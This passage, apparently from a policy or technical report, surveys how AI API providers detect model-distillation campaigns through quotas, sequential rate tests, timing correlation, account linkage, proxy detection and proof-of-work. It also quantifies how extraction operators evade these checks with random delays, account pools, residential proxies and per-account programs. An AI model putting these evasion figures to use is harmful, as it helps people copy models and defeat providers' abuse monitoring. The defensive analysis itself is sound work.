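A cumulative budget caps the total number of queries an account may make over a month or longer. An attacker needs about as many accounts under a budget of 3,000 queries a month as under a cap of 100 a day, but the monthly budget lets an honest customer with an urgent job use all 3,000 in an afternoon. Slowing down doesn't help the attacker, because the count doesn't reset until the month ends.

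Anthropic's spend caps are dollar budgets of this kind. They run from $500 a month on the lowest standard tier to $200,000 on the highest, and customers with custom terms have none. OpenAI also sets a monthly usage limit for each organisation. It advises developers to limit their own users by day, week or month, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds the limit. Developers are often better placed than OpenAI to do this, because all of an app's users may reach OpenAI through the same account.

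Providers can count distinct prompts as well as total queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes an attacker by a query budget (the total number of API calls) and a data budget (the number of different prompts the attacker has). An attacker with more calls than prompts can collect several answers to each prompt, for example by asking again where the first answer was wrong. An account that sends 50,000 queries but only 500 different prompts may be doing this, however slowly it sends them. It may also belong to a developer checking whether the model answers consistently.

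New accounts can start with lower limits. Google moves a project to its second paid tier once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, and to the third after $1,000 and 30 days. The billing cap rises from $250 to $2,000 and then to at least $20,000. OpenAI's tiers depend on total credit purchases. A waiting period delays even an attacker with enough money to meet a spending threshold immediately.

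Suppose a provider allows 100 queries a day for an account's first three days and 1,000 a day after that. An account that lasts five days can make 2,300 queries, compared with 5,000 if it had the full allowance from the start. An attacker therefore needs more than twice as many accounts to make the same number of queries, while an honest customer waits three days for the full allowance. Attackers can open accounts in advance and let them age, but this ties up money and gives the provider more time to find them.

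### Comparing use with price

Spending is a poor measure of volume on subscriptions because customers pay a flat fee however much they use. In their joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. The agencies recommend watching an account's usage ratio, which a provider can calculate by pricing the usage at API rates and dividing by the fee. A $200 monthly subscription with $3,000 of usage in a month would have a ratio of 15.

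A single programmer running several coding agents might reach the same ratio, so the provider has to compare the ratio with its other subscribers' usage. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* lists further signs from the advisory, including logins to one account from several addresses and client programs, and cautions that a sign may mean nothing on its own. The ratio is of little use for customers who pay by the token, since their bills rise with their usage.

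The agencies' advice to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage is also less useful when starting limits are low. If a new account may send only 100 queries a day, an honest developer can reach the maximum on the first morning. The provider would learn more from how many requests it refused, or from whether the account reached each higher limit as soon as it became available.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, reports that some operators avoid usage limits by dividing requests among pools of premium accounts, and that their central routing systems take remaining quotas into account. A lower cap at one provider may therefore only move the excess requests to other accounts or to another company.

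## Detecting slow and randomly delayed requests

Even when an account stays under every rate limit, a provider can check its logged request times for three signals. Rate is the number of requests the account sends within a window, such as an hour. Regularity is how evenly it spaces them. Synchrony is how closely its activity is related to that of other accounts. Random delay mainly weakens regularity. It lowers the rate only by slowing the campaign, and it weakens synchrony much less than an attacker might expect.

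### What random delay hides and what it costs

A common measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean. A script that sends a request exactly every 60 seconds scores 0. Requests that arrive at random moments score 1, and bursts separated by long silences score more than 1. If the script adds a random delay of up to 60 seconds to each gap, its score rises only to about 0.19, so its requests are still far more evenly spaced than random ones.

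Regular timing is evidence of automation, but it doesn't identify an attacker, because most of an API's honest customers are programs too. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) looked for automated logins in eight years of records from a US research laboratory. They tested whether each remote machine's logins were spread over the minutes of the hour and the seconds of the minute as a person's would be. The test flagged 363 instances. They examined the 79 flagged repeatedly and found 14 long-running automated jobs, including one that had run every six minutes for a year.

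The cost of delay is easiest to see for a program that waits for each answer before sending its next request. If it completes one request every *T* seconds and then adds a random wait of between 0 and *J* seconds, its throughput falls to

*T* / (*T* + *J*/2)

of what it was. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, measured this with programs that took about three seconds per request. Waits of up to 2, 6 and 15 seconds cost each program 25%, 49% and 72% of its throughput.

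The attacker can recover most of the speed lost to delays by running more programs at once. Under a low quota, waiting slows the attack very little because the programs would have been idle anyway. In one of Khilar's simulations, 40 programs shared 40 accounts limited to three requests a minute each, and waits of up to 6 seconds slowed the attack by only 2%. Delays therefore slow an attack mainly where the provider limits how many requests a customer can have in progress at the same time.

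### Adding up small excesses

Suppose a customer sends an average of 20 requests an hour, at random times, and someone who has stolen the key adds two more an hour. A limit of 31 requests an hour would be nearly useless for detecting the theft, because the customer alone would exceed it about once every five days, and the customer and thief together about once every day and a half.

A sequential test instead adds up evidence over many periods and stops when it has enough. The best-known version for detecting a change is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each period the monitor updates a running score,

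*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − *μ* − *k*),

where *x*ₙ is the latest count, *μ* is the normal average and *k* is a small allowance, usually half the increase the provider wants to detect. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold *H*. In the example *μ* is 20 and *k* is 1, so the monitor subtracts 21 from each hour's count. Normal traffic lowers the score by one an hour on average and keeps it near zero, while traffic at 22 raises it by one an hour. Since the score can't fall below zero, months of quiet use don't give an attacker credit to spend later.

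To estimate how long detection takes, Khilar, in *The Limits of Query Monitoring*, uses an approximation that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945. Here the monitor adds up logarithms. For each period, it calculates how many times more probable the count is under attack than under normal use, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the total. It raises an alarm when the total reaches ln(1/*α*), which normal traffic will ever do with a probability of at most *α*. Under attack the total grows by an average of *D* per period, so detection takes about

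ln(1/*α*) / *D* periods.

*D* measures how far attack traffic differs from normal traffic in one period. For random arrivals at a normal rate *λ*₀ and an attack rate *λ*₁ (a Poisson process), it is

*D* = *λ*₁ ln(*λ*₁/*λ*₀) − (*λ*₁ − *λ*₀).

For a rise from 20 to 22, *D* is 22 × ln(1.1) − 2, or about 0.097. With *α* = 0.01, ln(1/*α*) is 4.6, and detection takes about 48 hours.

| Requests an hour, up from 20 | *D* per hour | Hours to detection | Extra requests sent by then |
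|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.579 | 8 | 40 |
| 22 | 0.097 | 48 | 95 |
| 21 | 0.025 | 187 | 187 |
| 20.5 | 0.0062 | 743 | 371 |

Halving the excess makes detection take about four times as long, so the attacker gets about twice as many queries before the alarm. Lowering the false-alarm rate *α* from 1% to 0.01%, which a provider with many thousands of accounts would need, only doubles the detection time.

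To finish a 1,000-query search for an adversarial image before the expected alarm, a thief using this one account could add only about one query every five and a half hours, so the search would take more than seven months. With ten such accounts it would take little more than two days, because each account has to hide only 100 queries and the time falls with the square of the number of accounts. But the provider can also combine evidence across accounts if it knows which ones belong together. A rise from 20 to 21 takes 187 hours to detect on one account and less than two hours on 100 accounts tested together.

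### Why real traffic takes longer

The calculation assumes that the provider knows the normal rate and the size of the rise, that the attack is already running at a steady rate when the test begins, and that the hourly counts are independent and vary only as much as Poisson counts would.

Detection can take much longer if the provider misjudges the size of the rise. A test tuned to detect a rise from 20 to 22 requests an hour would need about 3,000 hours, or four months, to detect a rise to 21. The normal rate is uncertain too. An estimate from one week of data would typically be off by about 0.35 requests an hour, and one from a single day by 0.9, which is nearly as large as the rise from 20 to 21. An account opened for the campaign has no normal rate, so the provider can compare it only with other customers, whose rates differ by far more than two requests an hour. Tests for a change are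 therefore better suited to stolen keys and to totals over many accounts.

Real arrivals also vary more than Poisson counts. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud service. Arrivals were often bursty, with a coefficient of variation above 1, and no single statistical distribution fitted all the models. Traffic peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. One large model's traffic was bursty for two days and steady later in the same week. *FineServe* (2026) also found bursty arrivals, with patterns that differed between types of model. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found daily and weekly cycles on top of longer changes in which models customers used and how they used them.

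A provider therefore needs a separate normal rate for each time of day and day of the week, and has to keep updating it. If the variance of a customer's hourly counts is three times what the Poisson formula assumes, the 48-hour wait for detection grows to about six days, and a provider that kept the original threshold would get too many false alarms. Xiang and colleagues found that a few of the largest customers caused most of the irregularity, while most customers were stable and predictable, so a test on an ordinary account may work better than one would expect from the total traffic.

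### A precedent in slow password guessing

Javed and Paxson faced a similar problem in detecting attackers who guess passwords from thousands of machines, with a few attempts from each. Their records covered logins over SSH, a standard way of logging in to a remote computer, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory from 2005 to 2012. They first removed every machine that failed to log in 20 or more times in an hour on one server without succeeding, since a simple threshold would catch those.

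Javed and Paxson then applied a CUSUM to the whole site. They counted failures per 100 login attempts rather than per hour, so that a quiet night would not distort the failure rate. Legitimate users failed about 7 times in 100, with a standard deviation of 4.2, compared with about 2.6 if attempts were independent. The variance was almost three times as large because some users fail more than others, and somebody who has forgotten a password fails repeatedly. They used a distribution that allows for this extra variation.

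They set the test to detect 10 extra failures per 100 attempts, with *k* = 5 and *H* = 20. According to their model, it would raise a false alarm once every 3,720 blocks of 100 attempts, or about every two years at this site, and detect an attack after five blocks, or about a day. Lowering *H* to 10 would have cut detection time to three blocks but produced a false alarm every month.

A second stage, done partly by hand, looked for machines that had tried the same usernames or servers. Over the eight years the system found 99 attack periods, nine of which were false alarms. It identified 9,306 attacking machines and wrongly included 37 harmless ones. The longest attack lasted about a month and a half, and a detector that judged each machine separately would have missed all of them.

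The method can be adapted to prediction APIs, but its numerical results carry over less well. A failed login is unusual and slightly suspicious in itself, but an extraction query succeeds like any other, so a provider would have to count something else, such as requests refused for exceeding a quota or prompts that resemble a known template. The laboratory also handled only about 500 password logins a day, so 50 guesses were a visible share of the total. One of the models that Xiang and colleagues studied received 2.1 billion requests in a month, or about 70 million a day. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's campaign against Claude would have been about 4% of that traffic. Smaller campaigns would be hidden by the normal daily rise and fall in requests unless the provider first divided its traffic into narrower groups.

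### Why limited delays leave a long-run correlation

Random delay is an old way of hiding the link between two streams of traffic. Intruders often connect through a computer they have already broken into, called a stepping stone, so that the victim sees only that machine's address. A defender can look for a connection into a machine and another out of it whose packets follow the same rhythm. *Multiscale Stepping-Stone Detection* (Donoho, Flesia and colleagues, 2002) considers an intruder who delays packets to break up that rhythm but can tolerate only a limited delay, because a person is typing. It shows mathematically that such delays hide the correlation over short times but not over long ones, provided the connection lasts long enough.

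Hourly packet counts illustrate the reason. If no packet is delayed by more than 30 seconds, only packets from the last 30 seconds of an hour, less than 1% of it, can be counted in the next hour instead. An hour with heavy traffic on the incoming connection will therefore also have heavy traffic on the outgoing one. Donoho and colleagues also allowed for an intruder who adds dummy packets.

The result shows what is possible with enough data, but practical detectors can do much worse. *Tracing the Chain* (2026) trained a neural network to match the two sides of simulated stepping-stone connections. The network coped well with padding, but even modest random delays made it considerably less accurate.

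The theorem is most relevant to live relays like the one Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, whose customers were waiting for answers. The provider sees only the requests leaving the relay, so it can't match them with those going in. It can compare the relay's accounts with each other, but this helps only if the accounts share a schedule or queue. A program collecting training data has no customer waiting, so it can delay a request for days, as Xiaomi did when it replayed saved conversations. The delay is limited only by the operator's deadline for the data.

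### Accounts that act together

Deadlines also explain why groups of fake accounts on social networks tend to act around the same time. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe SynchroTrap, a system they ran at Facebook and Instagram, in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. They argue that attackers rent machines by the hour and sell services such as a given number of followers within a given number of days, so spreading the activity out costs them money.

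SynchroTrap counts two actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as a source address or a followed account, and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It measures the similarity of two accounts over a period such as a week by dividing the number of matched actions by the number of distinct actions, counting each matched pair once. If two accounts each act ten times and eight of each account's actions match the other's, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. The system groups similar accounts and flags groups above a certain size. In one month it found over 2 million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Security staff checked a sample of the flagged accounts and judged more than 99% to be malicious, but the check didn't measure how many malicious accounts the system missed.

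With a one-hour matching window, random delays of a few seconds or minutes make little difference. The shared object is harder to carry over to a prediction API. Two customers who each send 20 requests an hour match almost constantly on timing alone, so the provider has to require something else in common, such as an address or a prompt template. In February 2026, Anthropic reported synchronised traffic from accounts that also shared payment methods.

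### Accounts that take turns

In work on API timing, Khilar looks for almost the opposite pattern. If eight programs share 40 accounts and each waits for its answers, no more than eight accounts are busy at once, and when one falls idle another soon becomes active. The number of busy accounts therefore varies less than it would among independent customers. Khilar divides the variance of that number by the sum of the variances of the individual accounts. The ratio is 1 for independent accounts and about 0.2 for eight programs that are each busy 80% of the time and choose accounts at random. If the programs instead go through the accounts in a fixed order, accounts close together in the list are busy at overlapping times, which is a second signal.

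The tests for turn-taking and for a fixed order need only the times at which each request arrived and its answer finished. Delays of up to 15 seconds reduced the turn-taking signal from 20 to 4 standard deviations above normal, but reduced the fixed-order signal only from 36 to 24. When Khilar tripled the number of programs to make up for the lost throughput, the turn-taking signal disappeared, but the fixed order remained obvious.

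Khilar also added simulated campaigns to three hours of real traffic from a public model-hosting platform, each with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. When given a group of accounts to test, the system correctly classified 10 of the 11 simulated groups in every hour and left at least 96% of random groups of real accounts unflagged. When it had to find groups itself, it missed the simulated rotation in all three hours, but it did find a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. These totals are far closer than chance would allow, and random delays would not hide that. Nobody outside the platform knows who ran these accounts, and sharing work this way may be legitimate.

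A provider can also add its own delays. In another of Khilar's tests, the server delayed the end of randomly chosen answers by 150 milliseconds and checked whether requests on other accounts then started later. Such a shift can show that the same program is using the accounts. An attacker's random waits make the shift harder to detect, but more data can make up for this. Khilar calculated that the test would need about 40 minutes of traffic if the attacker waited up to 2 seconds, and 19 hours if the attacker waited up to 15 seconds.

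If each account in a campaign has its own program that never uses another account, the log looks exactly like that of unrelated batch jobs, and Khilar proves that no timing test can tell the two apart. This arrangement slows the attacker little when quotas are generous. When quotas were low and the attacker could run only a few programs, the best evasion kept 55–61% of the throughput. Copying ordinary users' pauses kept only 11–15%.

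The tests also can't distinguish a campaign from a company that spreads one job over several keys. If ten honest groups do this for every campaign, only 9% of the groups a site-wide search flags will be campaigns. Khilar therefore recommends starting from accounts that another alarm has identified and using timing to look for the rest. Given a fifth of a simulated group's accounts, the system usually ranked the remaining members well above unrelated accounts within 20 minutes, although in one test delays of up to 2 seconds spoiled much of the ranking.

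### How long to keep the history

A CUSUM needs only one stored number per account, plus the normal rate, but the provider needs a longer history to estimate that rate and to investigate an alarm. Javed and Paxson estimated when each attack began by subtracting the expected detection time from the time of the alarm, so their records had to go back at least that far. In the Poisson example, a rise from 20 to 20.5 requests an hour takes about 31 days to detect, so a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the start of the attack. Similarly, if a provider clears a stateful detector's store of past queries, a patient attacker can start afresh.

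A monitor needs at least several weeks of history to account for daily and weekly cycles in traffic. But if it continually updates the normal rate, an attacker can raise traffic slowly enough for the increase to be counted as normal. In Khilar's study of query content, a campaign that grew throughout the eight weeks used to set the thresholds cut one detector's success from 95% to 12%. Khilar advises keeping frozen copies of old reference data alongside the updated ones and checking whether the thresholds have drifted.

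Storage is a small part of the cost if the provider keeps only times and counts. At 50 bytes a record, 70 million requests a day take up 3.5 gigabytes a day, or about 1.3 terabytes a year. Keeping 4 kilobytes of text with each request would take about 100 terabytes a year. Comparing accounts is more demanding because a million accounts form 500 billion pairs. Cao and colleagues compared only accounts that shared an address or a target, and still needed a few hours on 200 machines to process each day's data and about 15 hours for the weekly analysis.

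Request times can reveal a lot about customers, even without the text of the requests. A year of them can show when a company's staff work, when they take holidays and when a product launch is near. Khilar notes that an eavesdropper can even infer the content of encrypted conversations from the timing and length of a model's output.

The tests need different levels of detail, kept for different lengths of time. Detecting accounts that take turns requires request times recorded to within a few seconds. Khilar estimates that finding a strong rotation among 100,000 accounts takes 3.4 hours of data in simulated conditions and almost three times as long in real traffic. A slow rise in rate takes weeks or months to detect, but hourly totals are enough. A provider could therefore delete exact times after a few weeks and keep hourly totals for a year, but it could not then search older traffic for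 accounts that took turns.

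## Linking accounts and source addresses to one operator

Timing tests work much better when a provider already suspects that certain accounts belong to the same operator. The provider can look for such accounts in its account records and request logs. The source address, the most obvious field to compare, is weak evidence because thousands of honest customers can share an address, and a single operator can send requests from millions of them.

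### Many people behind one address

IPv4, the older and still common version of internet addressing, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unused ones by the early 2010s. Many internet providers therefore put large numbers of subscribers behind one address without the subscribers knowing. Cloudflare filters traffic for other companies' websites, and two of its employees, Giotsas and Fayed, write in *One IP address, many users* that a single address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of people.

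Limits and blocks based on IP addresses hit subscribers who share an address hardest. Cloudflare's software classed 7% of requests from the average shared address as automated, compared with 13.1% from the average unshared one. Yet websites that use Cloudflare rate-limited the shared addresses three times as often, probably because shared addresses send proportionally 16 times as many requests, according to Giotsas (2025). The subscribers affected are mainly in Africa and parts of Asia, because the largest allocations of addresses went to North American and European organisations decades ago.

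Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise IP addresses shared by many people, so that websites could treat them less harshly. It uses the variety of traffic as well as the volume, because a thousand subscribers use different devices and visit unrelated sites, while a single busy program does not. It was right 98% of the time. Most of its errors were proxy or VPN addresses that it mistook for shared ones, so websites would treat senders disguised in this way more leniently. A prediction API provider would find this classification harder than Cloudflare does, because it sees only requests to its own service.

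Address reputation, a score based on past abuse from an address, has the same weakness. One abusive subscriber can lower the score for everyone who shares the address and for whoever receives it next.

### Millions of addresses behind one customer

A residential proxy service sends its customers' traffic through phones and home computers, so the requests appear to come from a household's address. Some owners are paid to take part, and others have installed an app without realising that it relays traffic. For *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024), Huang, Zhao and colleagues sent 58.5 million test requests through two such services and recorded 2.1 million different addresses. With that many addresses, Alibaba's operators could have used each one fewer than two times on average on their busiest day. An API provider that blocked the addresses would also block the households, some of which may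 be customers.

Some researchers have tried to recognise the proxied connection itself. In *BADPASS*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues compare the server's round-trip times at two layers of the connection. When a connection is proxied, the server exchanges lower-layer acknowledgements with the home device, while the encrypted session runs through that device to the proxy's customer. The two times nearly match on a direct connection, but the encrypted round trip takes longer on a proxied one because it covers more distance.

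Over about four months in 2022, Chiapponi and colleagues collected 92.7 million test connections, some direct and the rest through four proxy services. They flagged a connection when its two round-trip times differed by more than 50 milliseconds. The false-alarm rate was 0.04%, and the detection rate was about 98%, or about 90% assuming the worst network delays they had observed. The method does not flag shared carrier addresses or most VPNs. It would also miss a relay that receives a customer's request and sends a new one from its own server, because both round trips would end at that server.

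Huang and colleagues trained a model that needs only the first five packets of a connection. It found 93% of proxied connections, and 93% of those it flagged were proxied. In *Beyond RTT*, Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) put the false-alarm rate of this approach at 4%, or 40,000 false alarms per million direct connections. Their own detector for servers detected about 98% of proxied connections, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. In a test with 2,000 direct connections and 10 proxied ones, it found all 10 and wrongly flagged 4 direct ones, so 71% of its alarms were correct. Since the 0.2% is based on those four errors, the true rate could easily be twice as high. The test also covered only one proxy service and used simulated browsing as the direct traffic.

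Proxy services can interfere with these measurements. Chiapponi and colleagues thought this impractical because the services don't fully control the devices they use. Ali and colleagues later showed that changes in timing could cut the detection rate from 99% to 8% for detectors that rely on the round-trip gap. They did not test their own server-side detector against such changes.

Even a correct flag shows only that somebody used a proxy. Many people do so for privacy, and two accounts that use proxies may have different operators. A provider should therefore treat the flag as a reason to examine the account's other records.

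### The Sybil attack

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines whether a system can tell that two identities belong to different parties without a trusted authority to vouch for them. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for each other.

Without an authority, the only direct test is to demand something that one party could not do alone. The system might require every identity to solve a puzzle within a time limit, or to store a large file. Douceur proved that an attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass such a test as at least *ρ* identities, rounded down. The system can't make the test harder without excluding its weakest members. If it does not test everyone at once, the attacker can create any number of false identities by using the same computer for one test after another.

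Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If *q* members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who already has *q* accepted identities can add as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under conditions that no large system could meet.

The provider of a prediction API is a central authority because it decides who gets an account, but it usually depends on banks, phone companies and email services to establish who a customer is. Douceur warned that a system that relies on outside identity checks can lose their protection through an apparently unrelated change. His example was a storage network that identified computers by their addresses when new privacy features were about to make addresses easier to change.

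*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur did not explain how an authority could ensure that each person has only one identity. In practice, the authority needs a manual or in-person check, which is slow and expensive, and must also find and cancel stolen identities. Douceur's result about reuse also applies to cheaper checks. A phone number that verifies one account today can verify another next week unless the provider records the numbers used and checks new ones against them.

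### Evidence that survives a change of address

Linkage relies on those records. It takes an operator money or effort to avoid leaving each type of evidence in the table, but honest accounts can also share the same evidence.

| Evidence | What avoiding it costs the operator | Why honest accounts may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card or billing details | A separate means of payment for each account | Departments of one company, or members of a family |
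| Email domain, phone number, opening date | Separate details for each account, prepared over a long period | A class or a group of startups signing up together |
| Device and client software | Separate set-ups to build and maintain | Use of the same popular software |
| Other request metadata | Constant care by everyone who sends requests | A contractor working for several clients |
| Prompt templates | Rewriting that may make the answers less uniform | A published prompt or a widely used app |
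| A move to new accounts after a ban | Time during which the campaign collects nothing | Customers all reacting to an outage or a new model |

Request metadata has been very useful, perhaps because it is hard to keep staff behaving consistently over months of work. Anthropic used it to trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, but did not say which fields it relied on.

A ban can help the provider link accounts because the operator still has work to finish and moves it to other accounts. Suppose 50 accounts normally start sending heavy traffic each hour, and 500 do so in the hour after a ban. About 90% of the 500 are probably connected to the closed accounts. If the operator instead brought in the 450 replacements evenly over 30 days, they would add fewer than one account an hour, and the provider would not notice them by timing, but the operator would lose roughly half a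 month of work from the average replacement.

### How weak links add up, and how they go wrong

A provider can combine several weak pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios. The ratio for a feature is how many times more often two accounts share it when they have the same operator than when they don't. If the features are independent,

odds of a common operator = starting odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ …

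where each *r* is the ratio for one shared feature. The starting odds are very low. Among 100,000 accounts there are about 5 billion pairs, and if 100 of the accounts belong to one campaign, only 4,950 pairs do, or about one in a million.

Suppose two accounts share a carrier address (a likelihood ratio of 10), an unusual software set-up (20) and an opening date (30). Together these multiply the odds that one operator runs both accounts by 6,000, but only to about 1 in 170. If the accounts also use the same rare prompt template, with a ratio of 1,000, the odds become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

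However, the features are often not independent. Thirty students on one course may open accounts on the same day, from the same university network, and use their teacher's example code and prompt. The course explains all four similarities, but the formula treats them as independent evidence, so it would link the students' accounts to one operator with high confidence.

The provider can find whole groups by drawing a graph in which every account is a point and every sufficiently strong link is a line. This can connect accounts that have nothing directly in common. If one account shares a payment card with a second, and the second shares a template with a third, all three fall into the same group.

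A single false link can merge two unrelated groups of accounts. If it joins a campaign of 200 accounts to a company with 300 developer accounts, a provider that bans the whole group of 500 will close 300 harmless accounts. A stolen key can create such a link, because the victim's account starts to resemble the thief's other accounts.

The number of false links also grows with the number of accounts. If the provider wrongly links one pair in a million among 100,000 accounts, it creates about 5,000 false links, slightly more than the number of true links in the example. If it wrongly links one pair in 50,000 at random, each account has two false links on average. By a standard result about random graphs, about 80% of the accounts would then join into one group.

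Features that many accounts share should count for very little as evidence of a link. Otherwise, a single carrier IP address used by 1,000 accounts would link almost half a million pairs of accounts. The provider can also require two unrelated types of evidence for each link, and check whether a group has many internal links or is connected by only one. Someone still has to examine an account's own traffic before blaming it for what the accounts linked to it did.

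Even when accounts are correctly linked to one operator, that operator may be only an intermediary. Accounts used in Alibaba's campaign, for example, also carried other companies' requests. Payment and device records can show that one party controls a set of accounts, but not whose requests they carry.

### Raising the price of an account

Linkage will miss some accounts, so a provider may also want to make every account more expensive to obtain. If an account costs *p* and sends its daily cap of *c* queries for *L* days before the provider closes it, the operator pays an extra *p*/(*cL*) per query. With a cap of 1,000 a day and a life of five days, a $10 account adds 0.2 cents to each query and a $100 account adds 2 cents. A 1,000-token answer at $10 per million tokens costs 1 cent, so the $10 account raises the operator's bill by 20% and the $100 account triples it. Operators seem to make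 such calculations already. CNAS found a relay that lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses.

Stricter verification is one way to raise the price of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes it said operators exploited most often to set up such accounts. Honest students and new companies are likely to have the most trouble with these checks, since many lack a payment history or company records. Verification establishes only that the person in the documents exists, so an operator can still avoid the checks by buying or stealing a verified account.

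How much a deposit costs an attacker depends on whether the provider refunds it when closing an account. Under the same cap and account life, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have needed about 30,000 accounts in total but only about 1,640 at a time. If the operators got a $100 deposit back each time, they could reuse the money, much as Douceur's attacker reuses a computer, and would tie up only $164,000. If they lost it each time, they would pay $3 million. But the provider would then also keep $100 from every honest customer whose account it closed by mistake, and so would profit from its errors.

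Atli and colleagues discussed charging upfront for more than 100,000 queries, which would make it expensive to split a small attack across accounts. At a tenth of a cent per query, a block of 100,000 costs $100. An attacker who needs 100,000 queries and spreads them over 100 accounts would pay $10,000 instead of $100. A student who needs only 500 queries would also pay more, $100 instead of 50 cents.

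The charge would have affected Alibaba much less than the student, because a large campaign uses more of each block of queries it buys. If Alibaba had sent its 151 million exchanges through 3,500 accounts, each account would have used about 43,000 queries of its block, and the operators would have paid only 2.3 times the normal price.

### Making each query cost work

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes making the customer's software spend computing time on a puzzle before the server releases an answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the software has to find an ending for it such that a hash function, which scrambles any text into a fixed-length number, gives a result starting with *k* zero bits. The software can only guess, so this takes 2*ᵏ* attempts on average. The server can check the solution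 with one calculation.

The difficulty of the required work depends on how much the customer has learned about the model so far. To estimate this, the provider trains a set of "teacher" models on parts of its training data, 250 of them in some of the tests, and has them vote on each query. An answer reveals more when the teachers disagree. The server adds up how much each customer's answers have revealed and compares the total with that of an ordinary customer after the same number of queries. The required work grows exponentially with the difference.

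The table gives results for a model that reads handwritten digits. Atli and colleagues reproduced the attack that uses unrelated photographs.

| Sender | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Attacker with relevant images | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
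| Attacker with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Attacker with artificial images | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2% |

The puzzles slowed the attacker with unrelated photographs by a factor of almost 300 but had hardly any effect on the one with relevant images, who also made the best copy. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that relevant images may be hard to collect. That depends on the model, and for a language model almost any sensible text is relevant. At an illustrative 5 cents an hour for a rented processor, even 5.9 hours costs only about 30 cents.

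Splitting the queries among several accounts would weaken the defence further, since the server keeps a separate total for each customer and the work needed to solve the puzzles grows exponentially with that total. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that an attacker still has to solve puzzles on every account, and suggest basing each puzzle's difficulty on the query alone. They left this version for future work and did not test it against a Sybil attack.

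Honest customers might wait up to twice as long for answers, and those with slow computers would wait longer than others. The puzzles also use energy. cleverhans' *How to Keep a Model Stealing Adversary Busy?* (2022), a blog post about the method, suggests that customers could instead prove that they had waited, which requires special hardware, or pay more for queries that reveal more. But teachers disagree about difficult inputs too, so a doctor with an unusual scan might pay more than one with a routine case. For a large language model, running dozens of extra models to price every query would probably cost far more than answering it.

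### What each company sees and what it may share

A company can link only the accounts it can see, and an operator can split a campaign between the developer's own API and the cloud companies that host the developer's model. According to CNAS, routing services, which the agencies' advisory calls aggregators, can present their own credentials and addresses to the company that runs the model, and they divide requests among several such companies. The routing service has a record of which customer sent each request but is not obliged to share it. If the operator runs the routing software itself, no outside company has that record.

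These companies also have different incentives to detect a campaign. A developer risks helping a competitor if it misses one. A cloud company sells many developers' models, including those of some of the accused Chinese companies, and a routing service earns more when it handles more requests.

US law makes companies cautious about sharing what they know. The Stored Communications Act restricts when a provider may disclose customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but CNAS considers it unsettled how the Act applies to industry-wide sharing. Companies also worry about antitrust law because they compete with each other. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not be a problem, and Congress added an exemption in 2015. CNAS thinks distillation does not fit these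 rules neatly, because the operators misuse a commercial service rather than break into a network. It recommends official guidance to settle how the Act and antitrust law apply.

Guidance would not release a company from its contracts, such as AWS's promise not to share inputs and outputs with the developers. The wording of that promise might allow AWS to share payment or network details, unless other privacy terms forbid it.

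CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes of suspicious prompts and other signals through an industry forum, as technology companies already do with terrorist content. Two companies could then find out that they had received the same text without sharing the text itself. This would work well for the fixed passage in Alibaba's requests, but it would miss a template with small variations, because changing one word completely changes an ordinary hash. Hashing also does little to protect a phone number, because a company could hash every possible number and look for a match.

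Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and the NSA, CISA and FBI want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare activity routinely. This would also spread false links between companies. If one provider wrongly tied a customer to a campaign, that customer could lose access to several models at once, and a company that had received only a hash could not check the evidence for the link.

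## Comparing each query with earlier queries

A provider can use payment details, addresses and timing to link accounts without examining their queries. A stateful detector compares each query with earlier ones, so it can catch an attack in which every query looks harmless on its own.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe the general design. A feature extractor *H* turns each query into a short list of numbers or hashes, and a store keeps the results for recent queries. When a new query *x* arrives, the detector compares it with each stored query *x*ₕ and flags it if

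‖*H*(*x*) − *H*(*x*ₕ)‖ ≤ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that the provider chooses. The detector then responds, for example by rejecting the query or closing the account.

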